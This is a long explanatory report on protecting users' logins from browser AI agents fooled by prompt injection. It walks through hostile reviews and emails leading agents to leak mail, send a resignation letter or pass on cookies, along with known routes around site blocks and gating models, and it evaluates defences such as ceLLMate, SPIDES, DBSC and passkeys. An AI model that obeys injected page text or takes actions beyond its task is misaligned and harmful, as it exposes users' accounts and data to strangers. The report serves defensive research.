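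Keeping the password hidden still limits the damage. An attacker who misleads the agent can't try the password on the woman's other accounts, and the provider's stored copies of pages won't contain it. The approval prompt can also limit which accounts the agent enters, depending on which browser profile it uses. In the woman's everyday browser, Claude is already signed in to most of her accounts, and the prompt appears only where a session has expired. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts. If she isn't signed in to anything in that profile, Claude needs her approval before it enters any account whose login is in 1Password, and she can refuse it access to her email.

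## Which limits still hold when the agent has been fooled?

Once an agent has signed in to an account, other measures have to limit what it does there. *Building Browser Agents* favours limits enforced in code. A fair test of such a limit is to assume the model has already accepted a stranger's instruction, then check what the agent can still do and what useful work the limit prevents.

The woman with the webmail account asks her agent to find a quiet coffee maker at an online shop and put it in her cart. A customer review tells the agent to open her mailbox and send her latest messages to an outsider. The agent believes the review, and because it is working in her everyday browser, where she is signed in to her email, nothing else stops it from sending them.

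### Fewer logins

In Atlas's optional logged-out mode, the agent did not use the browser's existing cookies. It was not signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Without that approval, the fooled agent would have reached a sign-in page when it opened the mail site. It could still have sent the attacker anything the woman had typed into the chat, but not her emails.

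Logged-out mode also prevented the agent from doing any task that needs an account. For example, it could have added a coffee maker to a guest cart, but not checked which filters she ordered last time.

Atlas let users choose between logged-in and logged-out mode. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Stuckey's recommendation to use logged-out mode for anything that didn't need an account. Stuckey thought logged-in mode suited "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. But a trusted shop also displays reviews by strangers, so this advice would not have protected the woman. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" but objected to the rest of the advice because most users can't judge when it is safe to use logged-in mode.

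Atlas had a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, in which the agent was supposed to pause if the user switched to another tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank soon after Atlas came out. Both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application.

Brave keeps the agent's logins separate from the user's by default. When a user turns on its AI browsing feature, the browser creates a new profile with its own cookies, logins and site data. The woman is logged in to her mailbox only in her regular profile, so the fooled agent finds it signed out. Brave had released the feature in all its release channels by May 2026, but users still have to enable it in the experimental settings.

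A separate profile is more useful than logged-out mode because she can sign in to just the shop there. But the profile and its data remain after she closes the window, according to Brave's help pages. If she signed in to her email there for a task last week, an agent fooled by the review can still use that login today, as it could in a cloud browser.

### Blocked sites

A developer can also keep an agent off certain sites, whatever logins the browser holds. Brave's agent can't open the browser's own settings, pages without HTTPS, the Chrome Web Store, or websites that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous. Blocking the store is sensible because Microsoft found that agentic browsers sometimes downloaded malicious extensions without the user's approval. These blocks don't protect the mailbox, since it is an ordinary HTTPS site.

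Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Gmail evidently wasn't blocked, because Zenity Labs got Claude to send out the contents of a Gmail inbox. Developers have a reason to leave email open, since many people want help with it and a block would prevent every email task. But an email account can be used to reset the passwords of the user's other accounts.

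The block also has to apply to the page itself, however the agent gets there. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *ceLLMate* how they stopped a Browser Use agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for Chrome tries to keep the agent away from sites its task doesn't need. Parker, of Chrome's security team, explains that a gating function sorts origins into two sets. Gemini may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin. This would keep out a hostile advertisement, but not the hostile review, which is part of the shop's own page.

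After reading the review, the fooled agent proposes to open the mail site. Before Chrome adds a new origin, a second model checks whether it is relevant to the task. This model sees information about the proposed step but no unfiltered page content, so the review's text can't reach it directly. It should find the mail site irrelevant to choosing a coffee maker, in which case Chrome doesn't open it. The same check applies when a page itself tries to send the agent to a new origin.

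Chrome also limits model-written web addresses to known, public ones. Code enforces this rule, which should block the route Comet used to send out a 1Password login.

Relevance is harder to check. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find Chrome's criteria unclear and question how well the decision withstands malicious input. Hiding page content from the second model helps, but the agent that proposes the step has already been fooled and may supply a false reason. If it says the shop's discount code is in the mailbox, opening the mailbox looks like part of the purchase. Brave uses a similar second model and acknowledges that a hostile page can shape the agent's output to attack that model. The attacker then has to fool both models, which is harder but still possible.

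A strict gate would also stop the agent when the discount code really is in the mailbox. Google expected to adjust the balance over time. Its first version tracked only read-writable origins, so the agent could act on any site it was allowed to read. Parker gives no figures for how often the gate is wrong or how many legitimate tasks it stops. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach these boundaries. Chrome's defences still failed in Zenity's August demonstration with the deleted servers, but the demonstration doesn't show whether the gate itself failed.

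### ceLLMate

Agent Origin Sets limit which sites the agent can use, but let it click anything on a read-writable site. Finer rules about clicks are difficult to write because a click at the same point on the screen may open a message or delete it. Meng and colleagues solve this by checking the request the browser sends to the website after the click. Their system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that works with any agent.

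The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its requests and what each one does. For a shop, these might include viewing the cart, changing it and placing an order. The website or another trusted party then writes rules that allow an action, forbid it or attach a condition, such as a maximum price.

When the woman makes her request, a language model predicts which sites the task needs and selects the smallest set of rules that would let the agent finish. Its only inputs are her request and the list of rules. She confirms the selection, which then stays fixed unless she changes it. The request to open her mailbox goes to a site outside the selection, so ceLLMate blocks it, whether the agent types the address or clicks a search result. The model selected the rules before the agent read the review, so the review can't loosen them.

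An agent could get around a $50 limit on each order by placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one checkout.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement using two harmless tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. To simulate an agent completely under an attacker's control, they then ran scripts that directly attempted 12 attacks, including copying access tokens, deleting projects and giving an outsider access. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Each attack needed an action that the selected rules forbade, so the test shows that the software enforces its rules, but not that the rules will always be the right ones.

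In a separate test of 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, three AI models selected exactly the right rules at least 94 percent of the time in each category. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a price limit, they got everything right 81 to 97 percent of the time. Some mistakes gave the agent too much access. Others would have stopped it halfway, as when a model let the agent create a list but not rename it.

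The ceLLMate paper doesn't measure how many tasks an agent completes with ceLLMate running. ceLLMate made a series of page loads 7.25 to 15 percent slower, which is a small delay compared with the time the model takes. A bigger drawback is that ceLLMate rejects vague requests. For example, it gives the agent no permissions for "Purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't name a shop. This would frustrate people who want an agent to search the web for them.

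ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of an action that the rules allow. If the agent may comment on an issue, it may post anything there, including a secret it has read. The system also depends on websites to write their sitemaps and keep them up to date, a burden that Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand. Where a sitemap is incomplete, the user has only the protection she had before. ceLLMate doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, and it assumes that the agent has no developer tools. Claude in Chrome does have them.

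### SPIDES

ceLLMate checks what a request does but not what led the agent to make it. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, present a system that tracks whether a stranger's text could have influenced an action.

The site's operator gives each part of a page two labels, one for whether the operator vouches for the content and one for who may read it. On the shop's page, the price is trusted and public, the review is untrusted, and only the woman and the shop may read her saved card number. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

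The software also keeps a label for everything the model has seen so far, written (I_ctx, R_ctx). I_ctx is trusted or untrusted, and R_ctx is the set of parties who may receive the information. At the start, the context is trusted and anyone may receive it. SPIDES replaces a piece of content labelled (I, R) with a placeholder if

(I_ctx = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R

The first condition keeps strangers' text out of a trusted context. The second keeps out information that some of the context's permitted recipients aren't allowed to see. The agent therefore sees the coffee maker's price but only a placeholder for the review, so it never reads the instruction and can't follow it.

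But the woman wants a quiet machine, and perhaps only the reviews mention noise. The agent can have a second model, which has no tools, summarise the hidden reviews for her so that she can choose a machine herself. Or the agent can reveal the reviews and read them itself, which makes the attack possible. SPIDES then marks the context as untrusted for the rest of the task.

Her mail site is on the trusted list because she has an account there. The agent can open pages, click or submit forms on a trusted site without asking only if its context contains no untrusted content. The fooled agent's context does contain some, so SPIDES asks the woman before the agent opens her mailbox or clicks "Add to cart" at the shop, which is also a trusted site. On untrusted sites, the agent can continue without asking as long as it sends only information those sites may receive.

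Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, 50 of which used hostile instructions. Whenever these instructions reached the main model, the researchers replaced its response with the attacker's commands, so the results don't depend on how well a model resists. Without a defence, between about 58 and 96 percent of all attacks succeeded.

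SPIDES was compared with SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues that applies the same-origin policy to agents and prompts the user before data moves between origins.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks that succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 58% | 0% |
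| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 53% | 0% |

With three of the models, SPIDES reduced the share of completed tasks by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, because the provider's safety filters refused some files that contained credentials, and SPIDES hid those files from the main model. With SPIDES, model use cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as without a defence.

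SOPGuard did much better in Wang and colleagues' own tests, where it eliminated every violation and increased running time by at most 5.79 percent. Those tests covered only leaks between origins. In one of Zverev and colleagues' attacks, the agent received a direct message with instructions to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile on the same social network. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard didn't request approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. But it requested approval in all 25 runs of a harmless task in which the agent carried a product name from one site to another. SPIDES blocked the email leak in every run and let the agent finish the harmless task without approval in 21 runs.

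These results depend on correct labels, which the researchers wrote for their own websites. Real operators would have to label their pages and update the labels as the pages change. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if a shop forgot to label its reviews, the hostile one would get through. The labels also identify permitted readers by website rather than by person, so they can't distinguish a friend from a stranger who uses the same mail service.

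### When the task needs the mailbox

The coffee maker task didn't require the mailbox, which made the attack easier to block. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a harder case that the company's automated attacker found. The user asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, which meant working in the mailbox. There the agent read a hostile email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

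The table compares the two cases. The outcomes follow from how each measure is designed, since the published tests did not include either attack.

| Measure | Coffee maker, hostile review | Out-of-office reply, hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The mailbox is signed out | The agent can't do the task |
| Separate profile | The mailbox is signed out, unless she signed in there earlier | The agent can send the letter, but can't enter accounts that are signed out in that profile |
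| Block on email sites | The agent can't open the mailbox | The agent can't do the task |
| Agent Origin Sets | The gate should refuse the mail site | The agent can send the letter, unless another check stops it |
| ceLLMate | Blocks the mail site | Blocks the letter, if the site lists sending mail separately from setting a reply |
| SPIDES | Hides the review, or asks her before opening the mailbox | Hides the email, or asks her before sending the letter |

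ceLLMate does well here because an automatic reply doesn't require permission to send a new message. If the user had asked the agent to answer a colleague, the rules would have had to allow sending. The fooled agent could then have written something else entirely, or written to someone else if the mail site offered no rule about recipients.

OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions and to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Such a broad request would also weaken ceLLMate and Agent Origin Sets, because both derive their limits from the task.

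### Confirmation prompts

Several of these designs leave a decision to the user when the software can't make it. Chrome asks the user before Gemini opens banking and medical sites on a fixed list. It is also designed to pause before a purchase, a message or another step with serious consequences, but a model may have to recognise such a step first.

An approval prompt works best when the action looks out of place. If the woman is shopping for a coffee maker and her browser asks whether the agent may open her email, she has good reason to refuse. The prompt helps less when the harmful step resembles the task, as it did in the plan that Zenity Labs' tester approved before Claude shared a whole Google Drive.

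People also approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

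The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone approving actions in her own accounts. Anthropic was also about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, which gave it an interest in the result. But smaller studies of other agents are consistent with that result. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. A preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

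The wording of approval prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Brave asks the user for permission only when its second model flags an action as risky. It doesn't ask on each new site because its developers have found that people learn to ignore frequent, uninformative warnings. If the model misses an attack, the user never sees a prompt.

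Anthropic has gone further with auto mode, which lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones without asking the user. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

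Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea that people pay more attention to rarer, larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. However, people may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, not because it is dangerous. Also, most testers in the experiment approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fewer prompts would probably help, but each one also has to make the consequence of approving it obvious.

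SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about 18 prompts. The zero percent attack rate depends on Zverev and colleagues' assumption that the user refuses every unsafe request. If users refused only as often as Anthropic's testers did, most attacks that got as far as a prompt would succeed. A website can instead require users to sign in again for its riskiest steps, which takes more than a click on "Allow".

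## Can websites issue logins that are harder to misuse?

A website can issue a login that stops working soon after someone copies it to another computer. This limits the harm from theft, but a misled agent can misuse a login without copying it. To prevent that, the website must also restrict what the login can do in the user's own browser.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

An ordinary session cookie works on any computer until the session ends, so criminals trade in stolen ones. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies. Google worked with Microsoft to design an alternative called Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). The website still uses cookies, but they expire within minutes, and only the device where the session began can renew them.

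Renewal relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The browser signs a message with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome's guide for developers, describes the sequence:

1. The user signs in as usual, and the site's reply invites Chrome to register a key.
2. Chrome generates the two keys. It keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, which never releases it, and sends the public key to the site.
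3. The site stores the public key with the session and replaces the first cookie with a short-lived one. In Rubery's example it lasts ten minutes.
4. Once that cookie has expired, Chrome holds back its next request and asks for a new cookie. The site replies with a challenge, which is a value for Chrome to sign.
5. Chrome signs the challenge. The site checks the signature and issues another ten-minute cookie, and Chrome then sends the request it had held back.

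If the site uses a different challenge each time, a thief can't reuse an old signature. W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) covers only cookies, so a token in a page's local storage is as easy to copy as before.

### Ten minutes on two computers

Suppose, for illustration, that the woman's electricity company adopts DBSC with cookies that expire after ten minutes. A hostile page misleads her agent, which has debugging tools that can read cookies. The agent sends her current cookie to a thief and also keeps acting in her account for him.

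| Time | Thief's computer | Agent in her browser |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | No access | Chrome receives a new cookie |
| 9:04 | The copied cookie opens her account | The agent uses the same account |
| 9:10 | The cookie expires, and the thief can't sign the challenge | The cookie expires, and Chrome signs the challenge and gets a new one |
| 9:11 | The site refuses his request | The site accepts the agent's request |
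| 17:00 | The site still refuses him | The agent can still use the account |

A thief who copies the cookie at a random moment has five minutes on average before it expires. That is long enough for a program to download her bills or change the email address on the account. He could also have the agent send him each new cookie, but only while her browser is open and the agent is still following his instructions.

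The agent passes every check, because the site only checks that the request comes from the original device. W3C lists this among the problems DBSC doesn't try to solve, noting that it "will not prevent temporary access to the browser session" by an attacker on the user's device. The draft discusses malware, and argues that forcing it to act locally makes it easier to detect. That is less reassuring for browser agents, because a misled agent is a program the user installed on purpose, and it clicks and types as it always does.

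DBSC wouldn't have stopped Zenity's account takeovers through emailed codes either, because the attacker started a new session on his own computer. The site would have tied the session to that computer.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) would help protect the user if an agent uploaded a copied cookie to a stranger's website, but they might also interfere with authorised copying. Claude's built-in browser can import cookies from the user's regular browser, but a site with DBSC would probably sign the built-in browser out within minutes unless the import also let it use the private key.

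### Adoption in late 2026

Chrome added support for DBSC on Windows in version 145 (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). Support on Macs began with version 147, but Google is rolling it out in stages. When the security researcher Scott Helme tested it on his Mac, he found that Google had put his browser in a control group without the feature (Helme, *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*).

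Google's own accounts are the largest known use of this protection. *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for Google's business customers using Chrome on Windows and available to people with personal accounts. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" but give no figures. A Gmail session in Chrome may therefore already be protected. The protection wouldn't have prevented Zenity Labs' theft of a Gmail inbox, because the script worked inside the victim's browser.

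Few other sites have adopted Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Helme's company, Report URI, which collects security reports from websites, has offered DBSC at every login since September 1. About three weeks later, 67.7 percent of active sessions were using it (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Helme warns that his customers are mostly developers and security professionals, whose choice of browsers isn't typical. In November, the web hosting company Vercel began a slow rollout, which needed special handling for OAuth apps (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). Microsoft has added experimental support to ASP.NET Core, its toolkit for building websites (Lock, 2026, *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core*).

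Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, said in November that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported DBSC. If so, an agent built into another browser, such as Comet, would have ordinary cookies. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) shows that the teams behind Firefox's and Safari's engines had not taken a position on DBSC in February. W3C's design reviewers had objected that a design tailored to its first adopters would be harder to adapt later. Google's engineers replied that such a design would be easier for sites to deploy.

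A browser that doesn't support DBSC keeps an ordinary cookie, so a site can add the protection without locking anyone out. But the protection can disappear unnoticed. Chrome may skip renewal when the security chip is busy or the site's renewal server is unreachable, and it then uses a long-lived cookie if the site has left one in place. Helme also found two faults that turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work (*Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*). Rubery's guide suggests that sites with both a long-lived and a short-lived cookie require the short-lived one for sensitive operations.

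### Fresh checks and passkeys

A site can also ask for new proof of identity just before a risky step, such as changing an email address, paying someone new or connecting an outside app. This can stop a misled agent only if the agent can't supply the proof.

| What the site asks for | Could a misled agent in the browser supply it? |
|---|---|
| Password | Yes, if a password manager fills it in |
| Code sent by email | Yes, if the mailbox is open |
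| Code sent by text message | Usually not, unless the messages also appear in the browser |
| Code from an authenticator app | Not from an app on a phone, but possibly from a password manager in the browser |
| Passkey with a fingerprint or PIN | Not without the user's help |

A passkey is a private key that a person's device or password manager uses to sign in to one particular site. As with DBSC, the site sends a challenge and the device signs it, but with a passkey the device can first require a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The operating system usually displays that request outside the web page, so an agent that can only work in pages can't answer it. An agent with control of the whole desktop might be able to type a PIN it knew, but it couldn't supply a fingerprint. An emailed code only proves that someone can read the mailbox.

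W3C draws the same contrast between DBSC and WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. WebAuthn keys are for use with "explicit user intent", while DBSC's keys have to work silently, and W3C considers the two complementary. Helme is rightly pleased that his customers never noticed the change to DBSC, since a login that demanded a fingerprint every ten minutes would be too disruptive. But because DBSC's check doesn't involve the user, a site can't use it to tell whether a person wanted the action.

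A site that uses passkeys has to ask for a fingerprint or PIN, because some passkeys otherwise need only a touch or a click. A password manager that stores passkeys may also skip this check while its vault is unlocked. The check achieves little if the site lets anyone with access to the user's email replace the passkey.

Websites should also apply the check to the action itself, however the request arrives. OpenAI's block on Amazon's purchase button failed because Amazon accepted the same order through its chat assistant. If Amazon's server had required a passkey for any order to a new address, the researchers would have had to get past that requirement whichever route they used.

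The user can still approve the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a plumber through her bank's website, and a malicious invoice causes the agent to enter a stranger's account number. She expects a fingerprint request, and the one she gets typically shows the bank's name but not the payee's, so she has no reason to refuse. A bank can reduce this risk by showing the amount and the payee in its own phone app, where a browser agent can't change them. Since people tend to approve frequent prompts without reading them, sites should save such checks for a few steps with serious consequences.

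### A limited token for the agent

Instead of using the woman's session, an agent can use the OAuth standard to get its own login with fewer permissions. The agent's developer registers the agent with the site, and the site shows the woman a consent screen with the agent's name and the permissions requested. If she approves, the site issues the agent an access token. The agent's software sends this token with each request to the site's API, an interface for programs.

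Suppose the electricity company issued the agent a token that only allowed it to read bills. If a hostile message then told the agent to change the customer's address, the company's server would refuse the request, even if the message had fooled the model. The token could expire after a day, and the customer could cancel it without signing out. The company's records could also show which requests came from the agent, which an ordinary session log doesn't.

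These limits work only if the token replaces her session. An agent with a read-only token can still change the address on the company's website if it works in a browser where she is signed in. She would need to run the agent in a separate browser profile or without a browser.

The permissions may also be broader than the task requires. A mail service might offer permission to send email but no way to restrict the recipients.

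An access token is commonly a bearer credential too. A paper from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, discusses a remedy called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). DPoP does for OAuth tokens roughly what DBSC does for cookies, by requiring the app to show that it holds a private key when it uses the token. Vercel is working on DPoP for its command-line tool, according to Zorz.

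### The consent screen

The consent screen is an attractive target because one click can give an attacker a token that works from another computer and may keep working after the user signs out. An agent in a signed-in browser can make that click, and in Hossen's main tests, the agents did so in every run without defenses.

With Vercel's command-line login, a person starts the login in one place and approves it in any browser. Vercel tells users to verify the location, network address and time of the request before they approve it. If a stranger started the request, approving it would give the stranger access to the user's account. But a misled agent might approve without checking, and it may not know where its user is.

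Requiring a passkey with a fingerprint at the consent screen would at least involve the user in the decision. The screen would still need to show clearly which app gets access and what it can do, preferably in words that would let a user who expected a summary of her bills notice that something was wrong.

Many sites offer no such access, or offer it only to chosen partners. The agent then has to use the customer's full login or skip the task. A small electricity company may see no reason to pay for an API that few customers would use. A shop or publisher that earns money from ads has a reason not to build one, since a program that gets the data directly bypasses the ads.

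As a partial substitute, some business software lets the account's owner add another user with narrower permissions. The agent can then sign in as that user in its own browser profile. Household accounts offer this option less often.

### Letting websites recognise agents

If a site could tell an agent from its user, it could require a passkey for certain steps, hide the approval button on a consent screen, or record that an agent placed an order.

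Bots usually identify themselves by name, but others can copy the name, including that of Google's web crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth uses signatures instead. The bot's operator publishes a public key on its own domain and signs each request with the private key, so the site can verify which service sent it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

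The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on this in October 2025. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), lists access control and protection against impersonation among the reasons for the work. The group covers agents that work for a user but not how to identify that user, as slides from a planning meeting, IETF's *Web Bot Auth BoF* (2025), explain. Adoption is incomplete even at large companies; as of October 2026, Google signed only some of its agent's requests.

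Cloudflare wants to go further. In November it argued that websites bear most of the costs when agents stand between them and their customers, including disputed purchases and articles whose advertisements nobody sees. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the company is forming a coalition of unnamed members to take the problem to standards bodies. Cloudflare also offers sites a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one user of a shared agent, so that a site can block an abusive customer without blocking the agent's other users.

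Most of this concerns agents in cloud browsers. Cloudflare's paper separately treats agents that run on a user's own device, which are harder to identify. A developer would have to put a signing key on every customer's computer, where other software might be able to use it. The user and the agent also share one browser and one session, so the browser would have to mark which requests came from the agent. A browser maker could do that for its own agent more easily than an extension developer could.

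A signature also can't show whose instructions the agent is following, so recognizing agents is useful mainly for applying stricter rules to agents in general.

Those rules might also serve the site's own interests. Amazon tried to keep Comet's agent out of its shop while running its own shopping assistant, and reliable identification would make such a block easier to enforce. Cloudflare's tools also let sites block agents only on pages with ads, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promises site owners a way to charge agents for access, neither of which has much to do with protecting a user's login.

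The same objection applies to whoever keeps the list of approved agents. Agent Community's blog post *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but calls Cloudflare's programme "gatekeeping in the broader web context". Developers have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum amount of traffic, and an agent is dropped from the list if its traffic stops. The traffic threshold favours established companies, since a new agent that sites block will struggle to reach it. Developers who expect sites to block honest agents also have a reason to make theirs look like ordinary browsers, which may defeat the purpose of having agents identify themselves.

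Two newer proposals try to separate good traffic from bad while revealing less about the sender. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets a site admit the bots it wants and limit how many requests they make, without linking any request to a specific sender. Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are developing a protocol called PACT to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users, according to *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026). Such designs protect privacy better than a signature that names the operator. But a site that can't tell which agent sent a request has less evidence when a customer disputes an order, and somebody still has to decide which agents count as legitimate.
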